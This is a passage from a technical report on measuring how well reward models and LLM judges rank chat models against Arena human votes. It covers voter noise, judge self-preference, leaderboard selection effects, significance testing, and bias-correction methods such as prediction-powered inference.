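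At least for images and code, voters agreed with reviewers almost as often as reviewers agreed with one another, so Arena's votes are not obviously much worse than expert labels. Chiang and colleagues did find a gap, which they attributed to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which describes a public set of Arena votes, notes that voters judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves. This gives them an advantage over any reviewer, who has to guess what the prompt's writer wanted.

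### The ceiling on pairwise accuracy

Suppose 70% of voters would prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that perfectly predicts the majority will choose A. If the benchmark contains one randomly chosen person's vote, that vote will be for A 70% of the time, so the model scores 70% on pairs like this one. No reward model can do better without information about the individual voter.

Two randomly chosen voters agree even less often. If p is the share who prefer A, then

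agreement between two voters = p² + (1 − p)²

ceiling for a reward model = the larger of p and 1 − p

When p = 0.7, two people agree 58% of the time, while a reward model can match a person's vote at most 70% of the time. A reward model can therefore match people more often than they match one another.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* overlooks this difference. Three experts judged each of its 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound on accuracy and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But different splits of opinion can produce the same agreement rate. If 83% of experts would prefer the same report in every pair, the best possible accuracy is 83%. If experts would be unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, it is 71%. The model could therefore be 17 points below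 the best possible accuracy or only 6. If the test labels are majority verdicts of three experts, the best possible accuracy could be higher still, because a report that 70% of experts would prefer wins a majority of three 78% of the time.

The ceiling on agreement with Arena votes is also unknown, because each battle normally gets only one vote. Experts matched at least 73% of the votes on the battles that Chiang and colleagues used, so the ceiling there was at least that high. The best reward model in PPE matched 66.6%, but those battles were between other chat models, and their ceiling may be lower.

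How clearly votes separate models also depends on the task. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) collected 11,012 comparisons of marketing ideas from 678 professionals in the field. The top chat model, DeepSeek Chat, would beat the bottom one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, only about 61% of the time. This equals 78 Arena points, less than the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo on Arena in December 2023. The ranking also varied by country. Americans favoured o3, which ranked lower with British and Australian participants, although the differences were small enough that chance may explain some of them.

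Human votes can produce a good ranking of models even when people often disagree on individual comparisons. In *VisionArena*, the ranking from 516 expert labels had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the voters' ranking. *Ideation Arena* reports that its leaderboard stayed stable when the panel of experts changed, even though two experts agreed on only 57% of comparisons.

### When twelve judges agree and the voter doesn't

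If most disagreement with voters is noise, judges that disagree with them may still be right. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, September 2026) had twelve language models judge 1,460 English battles from 2026 and compared their verdicts with the votes. According to Arena, the models chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose those answers. For example, if voters chose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, a 70% increase would mean that the model chose its own answers in 68%.

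Han and Kim, who summarise the study, add that most judges favoured models from their own family and that the judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

When all twelve judges disagree with a human vote, one explanation is that the judges share a bias. They learned from similar data and may all reward the same features more than people do. The other explanation is that the votes are noisy. If a visitor votes carelessly or has unusual taste, even good judges will all disagree with the vote.

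The 60.6% figure fits both. Suppose the judges always pick the answer that most voters would prefer, and voters split 60.6 to 39.4 on average. The judges are then right every time. Now suppose instead that voters split 75 to 25, and the judges pick the majority's answer in a share s of battles:

0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.606, so s = 0.71

In this case, all twelve judges are wrong in 29% of battles. Han and Kim found the same problem in their own data, where three judges disagreed with the voter together over four times as often as independent errors would predict. They concluded that one vote per battle isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

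One weakness of the noise explanation is that when twelve judges agree on a battle, one answer should often be clearly better, and voters should mostly agree in those cases. A 61–39 split would be surprisingly close. The judges therefore seem likely to share some bias, but without repeated votes there is no good estimate of how much.

Self-preference is also hard to interpret when human votes are the only standard, since a strong language model may prefer its own answer because that answer is correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Much of the strong models' self-preference was justified, but they still favoured their own answers in some cases when those answers were wrong.

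Even those errors may not be favouritism, because a judge that can't answer a question correctly may accept a wrong answer from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a 2026 conference paper, takes questions the judge gets wrong and compares its verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on another model's. It counts only the extra approval the judge gives its own answers as self-preference.

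These studies all concern LLM judges. A scalar reward model doesn't write answers, so it can't favour its own, but the ambiguity about votes applies to it too.

### How few votes can change the order

Noise averages out slowly, and the order of two close chat models can depend on a handful of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Their method estimates each vote's effect on the rating gap between two chat models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the ratings to confirm the change. In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes swapped the top two chat models, both versions of GPT-4. In each removed vote, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a chat model ranked below fortieth.

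Upsets like these have the most influence because each result shifts the Bradley–Terry scores in proportion to how unexpected it is. When a chat model with a 95% chance of winning loses, the scores shift almost twice as much as when it loses to an equally strong one. But for a chat model with 5,000 votes, removing one such upset raises its score by less than 0.2 Arena points. Two votes could swap the leaders only because the leaders were almost exactly tied.

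The finding is therefore less alarming than it sounds. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a similar ranking of the NBA. But the finding shows that ranking first can mean little. Confidence intervals don't always reveal this. Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where one chat model was the only leader even after accounting for these intervals, but removing a small share of votes ended its sole lead.

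The MT-bench ranking was much more robust, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues think this is because its voters were experts, mostly graduate students, and its 80 questions were designed to separate chat models. Its six chat models also ranged widely in ability, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which may explain part of the result. Replacing people with LLM judges didn't consistently make rankings more robust. On Arena data, removing nine of 49,938 LLM verdicts changed the leader.

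*The Leaderboard Illusion* shows the noise in human votes more directly. Its researchers, several from the AI company Cohere, entered the same chat model, Aya-Vision-8B, on Arena twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other chat models in between. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. But this also means that that many votes could not confirm a reward model's prediction that two chat models differ by 17 points. Leading chat models usually get more votes and have narrower intervals.

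### Selection and unequal access

A developer can exploit this noise by privately testing many versions of a chat model and publishing only the one with the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private entries from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest score will be too high because it belongs to the luckiest version.

Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives 11 to 14 points, because a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 5 or 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions will on average be rated 2.25 standard errors too high. The gain disappears as new votes arrive. In its reply, Arena said it would mark a score as provisional until the chat model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

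*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated much larger gains, but Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in that simulation arbitrarily. The spread matters because real versions aren't equally good. When Cohere entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, they scored 1059 and 1097. If such a gap is real, voters do prefer the higher-scoring version, so picking it isn't a statistical error. But that version may be better mainly at pleasing Arena's voters.

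Access to Arena's data makes it easier to optimise for its voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. In its experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a chat model's training from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on Arena Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this benchmark uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the result doesn't show an equal gain in human votes.

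At least one chat model was clearly tuned to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly released version separately and changed its policies. More votes can't correct for this kind of tuning, because voters do prefer the tuned model's answers.

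*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* finds that voters' standards have risen over time, even for fixed versions of chat models. If the standard rises equally for both answers in a battle, it shouldn't change which one voters prefer. But it can turn a win into a vote for "both are bad", so a reward model trained on old votes may not accurately predict how often people now reject both answers.

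### Arena's factuality adjustment

In July 2026, Arena introduced a second ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, on the grounds that checking claims is slow and voters may not do it. It is an option on the text and search leaderboards, not the default. Arena calculates it as follows:

1. It samples battles and extracts the individual claims in each answer that someone could check on the web.
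2. Search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true.
3. A formula compares the average probability for the two answers and turns the difference into a fractional vote.
4. A single set of Bradley–Terry strengths is fitted to the human votes and the factuality votes together.

Apart from a small technical penalty, step 4 minimises

(1 − w) · (loss on human votes) + w · (loss on factuality votes)

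where w is 25% by default. Suppose chat model A wins 53% of human votes against B, a lead of 21 Arena points, but only 40% of the factuality vote. With two chat models, the combined share is 0.75 × 53% + 0.25 × 40% = 49.75%, which puts B slightly ahead.

By launch, Arena had checked over 2 million claims, and 87% of those in ordinary text battles were true. Factuality correlated positively but only weakly with human preference. Most of the chat models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's and Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Unlike style control, weighting factuality adds something that voters may not have noticed.

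The new standard also has problems. An answer that makes no checkable claims, such as a refusal, can't lose on factuality, though it should lose human votes. Averaging over claims gives a wrong date in an aside the same weight as a wrong dose of medicine. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people. The 25% weight is also a choice about how much accuracy should matter, and no number of votes can show that it is right.

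### Is the reward model wrong, or are the voters?

If a reward model ranks model B above model A but Arena's votes rank A above B, there may be too few votes, the reward model may be biased, or B may be better in a way that voters miss. Three kinds of evidence could help separate these explanations.

Repeated votes on the same pair of answers would measure the noise. On a pair that splits voters 70 to 30, a single vote goes against the majority 30% of the time, a majority of five does so 16% of the time, and a majority of eleven 8%. With 101 votes on each battle where Arena's twelve judges agreed, the judges should match the majority about 98% of the time if noise explains all their disagreement with single votes and voters split 61 to 39 on each battle. In the example with a 75–25 split, they would match it only 71% of the time. The main difficulty is that the extra voters would not have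 written the prompt. Repeated votes also can't reveal an error that most voters make.

Expert labels can reveal such errors, particularly if the experts have time to check claims and discuss their reasons. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with doctorates ranked research reports and agreed 63% of the time at first, then about 85% after discussing the cases on which they differed. Much of the initial disagreement therefore didn't come from fixed differences in taste, although some annotators may have deferred to a confident colleague. If experts who haven't seen the scores agree with the reward model on most disputed pairs, the voters probably missed something.

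Verifiable tasks, such as maths problems or programs with tests, can be scored without human opinion, so they can show whether a reward model prefers correct answers that voters reject. The 2024 reward models in PPE were only moderately better than chance on such tasks, so greater accuracy is unlikely to explain most of their disagreements with voters. These tasks also can't settle which of two sound answers is clearer or more useful, which may be the only difference between two leading chat models.

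Arena has checked the facts in about 130,000 text battles that also have human votes, and it has a reward model trained to predict such votes. It could test whether the model reproduces voters' mistakes by taking the battles in which voters chose the less accurate answer and reporting how often the model did the same. If the model usually chose the more accurate answer instead, its pairwise accuracy would fall, even though its choices might be better than the votes.

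## Statistical tests of a reward model's resolution

A reward model that scores chat model A above B on 500 prompts might not do so on another 500. A statistical test on the scores estimates how likely a lead that large would be by chance alone. The test can't show whether people would also prefer A, which has to be checked against human votes.

### Paired differences

The test should compare the chat models prompt by prompt, using the score differences d described earlier. The average of these differences over n prompts has a standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one set of prompts to another:

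standard error = standard deviation of d / √n

An average difference between the two chat models' reward scores is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true average difference were zero, a gap this large would appear in only 5% of tests.

Pairing removes the variation between prompts. Suppose each chat model's scores have a standard deviation of 3, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8 because both models score low on the same prompts. The per-prompt differences then have a standard deviation of 1.9, and with 500 prompts the standard error of their mean is 0.085. Treating the scores as two unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.19, and this unpaired test would need five times as many prompts to match the paired test's precision.

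People often check instead whether the two chat models' 95% confidence intervals overlap, which is much stricter than a paired test. In the example, a gap of 0.17 is significant under the paired test, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 0.53.

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula, which is useful for medians and Bradley–Terry strengths:

1. Draw n prompts at random from the n in the test, allowing repeats.
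2. Keep both chat models' scores together for each prompt, and recalculate the gap.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

For example, suppose the differences on five prompts are 4, −3, 5, −2 and 1, with a mean of 1.0. One draw might be 4, 4, −2, 1 and −3, with a mean of 0.8. Another might be −3, −3, −2, 5 and 1, with a mean of −0.4. If the final range includes zero, the test hasn't separated the two chat models.

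### Related prompts and repeated answers

The formula for the standard error assumes that the prompts are independent. Arena Hard's 500 prompts come in pairs from 250 topics, and a chat model that does well on one prompt about a topic will often do well on the other. If groups of m related comparisons have a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

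With pairs and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.2, so 500 prompts are worth about 417 independent ones.

The loss is larger when each chat model answers the same prompt several times. With ten pairs of answers to each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 comparisons are equivalent to only about 182 independent ones. Counting them as 1,000 would make the standard error less than half its correct size. Averaging the differences for each prompt before calculating the standard error corrects this, as does a bootstrap that draws whole prompts or topics. New prompts are needed to reduce the error from variation between prompts, since extra answers reduce only the error from randomness in what a chat model writes.

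### How many prompts a test needs

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of prompts is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · w(1 − w) / (w − 0.5)²

where w is the win rate that the reward model would give with unlimited prompts. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Win rate | Equivalent lead in Arena points | Prompts needed |
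|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |

A test with 380 votes, the figure given earlier for a 55% win rate, has only 50% power. The expected result falls on the significance threshold, so half of all such tests miss the difference.

These numbers also depend on how the reward model changes the human win rate. If it agrees with 65% of human votes and its errors are evenly spread, a human win rate of 55% becomes a reward-model win rate of 51.5%, and the test needs 8,700 prompts. If the reward model exaggerates the difference, as in the earlier α = 2 example, 55% becomes 57.5%, and 340 prompts are enough.

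A test with 500 prompts has 80% power only for leads of about 43 Arena points or more, which is larger than the gap between first and twenty-second place in November 2026. If the true win rate were 52%, the test would detect the lead only 14% of the time, and would exaggerate it when it did, because an observed win rate has to reach 54.4% to be significant. A non-significant result from such a test is therefore very weak evidence that two chat models are equally good.

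A test that uses the size of the score differences can need fewer prompts than one that only counts wins. At the earlier ratio of 0.05, which corresponds to a 52% win rate, a test on the mean difference needs about 3,100 prompts, compared with 4,900 for a test that counts wins. A few extreme scores can cancel this advantage.

### Testing many pairs

Twenty-two chat models make 231 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 12 significant differences on average.

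The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.02%. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it raises the number of prompts needed to detect a 52% win rate from 4,900 to about 12,900. Holm's method gives the same protection and sometimes detects more differences. It tests the smallest p-value at 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest at 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one misses its threshold.

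The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni or Holm. It aims to keep the expected share of false findings below 5%. With m tests, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and treats the k smallest p-values as significant. If four pairs have p-values of 0.005, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, Bonferroni and Holm find only the first significant, while Benjamini–Hochberg finds the first three significant. The method is better suited to a broad leaderboard, where a few errors do little harm, than to a decision about which chat model to release.

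A developer who plans a single comparison between a new version and the old one doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. But trying several reward models and reporting the most favourable result is also multiple testing. With five independent reward models and no real difference, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 23%.

### Measures over many chat models

Several measures summarise how well a reward model separates a whole group of chat models. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, published in April 2024 to introduce Arena Hard, uses three:

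- Separability is the share of chat-model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.
- Confidence agreement covers only the pairs that human votes clearly separate. A pair counts as +1 if the reward model separates it in the same order, −1 if it separates it in the opposite order, and 0 if it can't separate it. The measure is the average.
- The Brier score treats a ranking as a set of forecasts. The bootstrap results give a probability that A is better than B, and the score is the average squared difference between this probability and the human result (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

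Separability resembles an older measure from information retrieval. Sakai (2006), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics Based on the Bootstrap*, defined a metric's discriminative power as the share of system pairs for which a paired bootstrap test finds a significant difference. Because the test is paired, it can detect differences between systems whose confidence intervals overlap. Like separability, discriminative power does not require human judgments of which system is better.

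Soft pairwise accuracy comes from machine translation. Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed it as a replacement for counting the pairs of systems that a metric orders correctly. For each pair, one-sided tests on the human ratings and on the metric's scores each give a p-value. It is near 0 if A is clearly better, near 0.5 if the two are about equal, and near 1 if B is clearly better. The measure is the average over all pairs of

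1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

Suppose the human p-value is 0.45 and the metric's is 0.55. Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts this as an error, but soft pairwise accuracy gives it 0.90, because both tests show that the systems are almost tied. Thompson and colleagues found their measure more stable than pairwise accuracy with fewer systems or fewer human ratings. It became the official system-level measure at the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation, according to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026).

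The next table shows all five measures for one pair in which voters clearly prefer A (p = 0.01). Its three columns are for invented reward models.

| Measure | Sure that A is better (p = 0.01) | Leans towards B (p = 0.60) | Sure that B is better (p = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Discriminative power | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confidence agreement | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
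| Soft pairwise accuracy | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

A reward model that is confidently wrong gets a perfect score on separability and discriminative power. It scores lower on the other three measures than a model that is wrong but unsure, as LMSYS argues it should.

As LLM judges on Arena Hard, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had similar separability (87.4% and 83.7%), but their confidence agreement with Arena differed more (89.1% and 66.7%). Frick and colleagues calculated the three LMSYS measures for the reward models in PPE, and the table shows some of their results.

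| Reward model | Separability | Confidence agreement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 84.7% | 93.9% | 0.07 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 78.4% | 69.7% | 0.20 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.8% | 84.9% | 0.10 |
| Longer answer wins | 76.3% | 35.6% | 0.33 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 75.3% | 64.4% | 0.22 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 69.5% | 87.9% | 0.07 |

A rule that always picks the longer answer separates almost as many pairs of models as ArmoRM does, but often puts them in the wrong order. The published percentages imply that voters clearly separated 132 of the 190 pairs. Of those 132, the length rule must have confidently ordered at least 20 the opposite way from voters, while ArmoRM did so for at most 10. The length rule's Brier score is worse than 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% every time.

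Skywork-Gemma has the opposite weakness. On coding prompts, its separability dropped to 26.8% and its confidence agreement to 54.2%, although its ranking still had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. It ordered the chat models mostly correctly, but it was too inaccurate to separate most of them with statistical confidence on so few coding prompts.

A benchmark can correlate strongly with a reference ranking and still fail to separate most pairs of models. MT-Bench, which uses 160 prompts, had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with Arena's ranking of 20 chat models, but it separated only 22.6% of the pairs, and its confidence agreement was 26.1%.

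None of these measures gives a reward model's resolution directly, because they all average over wide and narrow gaps. To estimate it, a researcher could group chat-model pairs by the gap in their Arena scores and calculate the share that the reward model separates in the right order. If the reward model correctly separates at least 80% of pairs 30 to 40 points apart, but not of closer pairs, its resolution is about 30 points. Each group needs many pairs that the votes separate clearly, and PPE has only 132 of these in total, so any estimate for narrow gaps would be rough.

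### Noise and bias

Adding prompts narrows a confidence interval but doesn't reduce bias, so the interval can become less trustworthy as it narrows. Suppose a reward model overstates A's win rate by 2 percentage points. With 500 prompts, the usual 95% interval contains the true win rate 85% of the time. With 5,000 prompts, it does so 19% of the time, and with 20,000, almost never. The bootstrap doesn't help, because every sample it draws contains the same bias.

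Repeating the comparison on a second set of prompts can help distinguish noise from a stable preference. If the reward model's ranking of the two chat models changes, the first result was probably noise. If the ranking stays the same but clearly contradicts the human votes, the reward model is probably biased relative to those voters. Once noise is small, the reward model's resolution is limited by how much its bias differs between the two chat models.

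High agreement on single answers doesn't rule out a large bias in a chat model's overall score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge agreeing with the true labels in a share r of cases can still misstate a chat model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, it can reliably order two chat models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement. To guarantee the right order for a gap of 2 percentage points, agreement would have to exceed 99%.

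In the worst case, a judge that is weaker than the chat models can reverse their order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the 80 plus 10 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, each extra correct answer counts as an error, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is better. Dorner and colleagues show that this reversal always happens when there are only two possible answers and each chat model is right wherever the judge is. Preference scores have no answer key, but a reward model can make the same mistake if it penalises improvements that it fails to recognise.

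### Correcting scores with a few votes

A small set of human votes can correct a large set of automatic scores. Prediction-powered inference does this by measuring the reward model's bias on the prompts that have votes and subtracting it from the result on the rest. For a win rate, the estimate is

λ · R + H − λ · R′

where R is the reward model's win rate for A on the prompts without votes, and H and R′ are the voters' and the reward model's win rates on the prompts with votes. The weight λ sets how much to rely on the reward model. At λ = 0 only the votes count, and at λ = 1 the method applies the full correction.

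Suppose the reward model scores A higher on 58% of 10,000 prompts without votes. On 500 prompts with votes, it scores A higher 57% of the time, while voters prefer A 51% of the time. The full correction gives 58 + 51 − 57 = 52%. With λ = 0.3, the estimate is 17.4 + 51 − 17.1 = 51.3%. The standard errors in the table assume that the reward model matches 65% of the votes.

| Method | A's win rate | Standard error |
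|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.0% | 0.5 points |
| Votes only | 51.0% | 2.2 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 52.0% | 2.7 points |
| Partial correction (λ = 0.3) | 51.3% | 2.1 points |

The reward model alone reports a certain win for A, but the votes don't support one. The full correction is less precise than the votes alone, because this reward model is too inaccurate to deserve full weight. The best weight is

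λ = covariance of votes and verdicts / (variance of verdicts × (1 + n/N))

where n is the number of prompts with votes and N the number without. In this example it is 0.29, and using it makes 500 votes as precise as about 550.

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Bradley–Terry strengths. The extended method adds the loss on the automatic verdicts, weighted by λ, to the loss on the votes, and subtracts the automatic loss on the prompts that have votes. In a test with LLM judges on about 16,000 Arena votes for 20 chat models, the correction increased the effective number of votes by 20% to 35%, depending on the judge. At best, 200 votes with the correction gave estimates as precise as 270 votes without it. These gains are larger than in the example above, perhaps partly because a judge's strength of preference provides more information than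 a plain win or loss.

The method stays unbiased even with a poor reward model, as long as the prompts with votes are a random sample of all prompts. If people vote mostly on easy prompts, the measured bias may not apply to hard ones. Boyeau and colleagues give a version that adjusts for known differences of this kind. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) presents a method that adjusts how much it relies on an automatic judge as evidence of the judge's accuracy accumulates, and reverts to human data when the judge is too inaccurate.

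### Why the saving is small

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any unbiased correction of this kind can achieve. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the verdicts. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the chat model succeeds. The labels are then worth at most twice as much, so the judge saves at most half of them.

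This is because a strong chat model makes few errors, and a weaker judge can't reliably identify them. Suppose a chat model gets 90 of 100 questions right and the judge makes ten mistakes. Even if the judge rejects all ten wrong answers, it also rejects ten right ones, so only half of the 20 answers it rejects are wrong. ρ² is then 0.44, and the labels are worth 1.8 times as much.

In tests on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, the best possible factor was always below 2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor for a judge's plain verdicts exceeded 2 only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues note that the limit can be higher if judging is much easier than the task, or if there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator.

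The factor-of-two limit doesn't directly apply to a trained reward model, because its accuracy on votes usually exceeds the 50% win rate of two evenly matched chat models. The formula still applies, and it gives an even smaller saving for close chat models. If errors are evenly spread, ρ equals 2a − 1, where a is the share of votes that the reward model matches. Under this assumption, ρ² is 0.11 and the factor is 1.12 for Athene-RM-70B, which matched 66.6% of PPE's votes. Detecting a 52% win rate would then take about 4,400 votes instead of 4,900. Halving the number of votes needed would require a reward model that matches 85% of votes, but experts in most of the studies described earlier agreed with one another about 80% of the time or less.

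The limit applies to methods that estimate the bias separately for each chat model. Estimating it from older chat models, as Zhou and colleagues do, requires fewer new votes but assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

### Weighting judges by sensitivity

Without any votes, researchers can still compare judges with one another. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k its own sensitivity, γ, in the Bradley–Terry model:

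P(judge k prefers A) = σ(γₖ(s_A − s_B))

If A's strength exceeds B's by 0.5, a judge with sensitivity γ = 2 prefers A 73% of the time, while a judge with γ = 0.2 does so only 52% of the time. The method estimates strengths and sensitivities together, so verdicts from insensitive judges count for less. The study used LLM judges, but the formula would also work for a panel of reward models.

In simulations with judges of varying sensitivity, treating all judges as equal biased the strength estimates, and the resulting 95% intervals missed the true values more often as the number of comparisons grew. Weighting the judges kept coverage close to 95%. On an old set of Arena conversations, weighting ten LLM judges raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996.

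It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues present as a correction. But GPT-4's strength was 0.728 and Claude-v1's was 0.725, each with a margin of about 0.21, so the data don't establish which was better.

The formula has a sensitivity term but no bias term like the h in Zhou and colleagues' equation. If most judges favor long answers, the method rates chat models that write longer answers as stronger, and it gives the most weight to the judges that favor length most consistently. Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work. This gap is serious for reward models because different reward models often overrate the same chat models.

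### Allowing for unknown judge errors

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) widens the confidence intervals to include uncertainty about the judge. Suppose a judge approves 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A chat model with 60% good answers gets a 60% approval rate, and one with 50% good answers gets 55%, so the judge ranks the two models correctly. Vossler and colleagues prove that the ranking is always correct for binary scores if the judge approves good answers more often than bad ones and its error rates are the same for every chat model.

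If the error rates are known, the true share of good answers can be calculated from the approval rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these rates in its estimate. But if the judge approves 40% of the second model's bad answers instead of 30%, that model's approval rate rises to 60%, the same as the first model's. With three or more levels of marks, it can be impossible to recover the models' order even if the error rates are constant.

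The Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible error rates, lets them vary between chat models, and calculates which rankings fit the judges' marks. The table shows how often 95% intervals for a chat model's rank contained its true rank on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Bootstrap | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU Pro | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | 37% | 74% |
| SummEval | 73% | 92% |
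| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% |

The bootstrap intervals were often far too narrow because they reflect only the choice of questions. The Bayesian method's intervals were much better, though their coverage on Omni-MATH was still well below 95%. Its rankings were only slightly more accurate on average and were no better on GPQA. Its main benefit is therefore a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty in rankings based on the marks, and close chat models may each have a wide range of possible ranks.

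The results also depend on the starting assumptions. When Vossler and colleagues allowed error rates to vary more between chat models, the new ranking's correlation with the original stayed above 0.95 on three benchmarks but fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH and 0.77 on MMLU Pro. The method uses marks on a scale with a few levels, so applying it to a scalar reward model would require grouping the scores or changing the model.

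### Intervals for a new chat model's rating

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, use past errors to predict how far a new chat model's automatic rating may be from its human one. Their method, conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. For each of n older chat models, calculate an automatic rating and its bootstrap standard error.
2. Divide the gap between the automatic and human ratings by that standard error, ignoring the sign.
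3. Sort the results. For a 90% interval, take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. Give the new chat model an interval of q standard errors on either side of its automatic rating.

With 54 older chat models, q is the fiftieth smallest result. If q is 6 and the new model's standard error is 10 points, the interval extends 60 points either way. An ordinary 95% interval would extend only about 20 points either way, because it does not account for the judge's bias.

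Kargi and Salinas tested eight LLM judges on 55 chat models from Arena. When each verdict counted as a win, loss or tie, the judges' rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking. But the ratings were off by 28 to 63 points on average, and the typical 90% interval was between 132 and 261 points wide. The ratings of all 22 leading chat models of November 2026 span a range several times narrower than 132 points.

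Much of the error arose because the judges rated strong chat models too high and weak ones too low. Converting each score difference into a calibrated probability, much as Arena's AutoEval does with fractional votes, reduced the average error to 17.9 points and made the intervals much narrower. That is still more than twice the 7-point gap between the top two chat models in November 2026. But two similar chat models may share some of the error, which would make the estimated gap between them more accurate than either rating.

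The 90% guarantee holds on average across new chat models that resemble the older ones. It doesn't hold separately for the strongest models, and it may fail for a chat model whose developer trained it to score well with the same judge.
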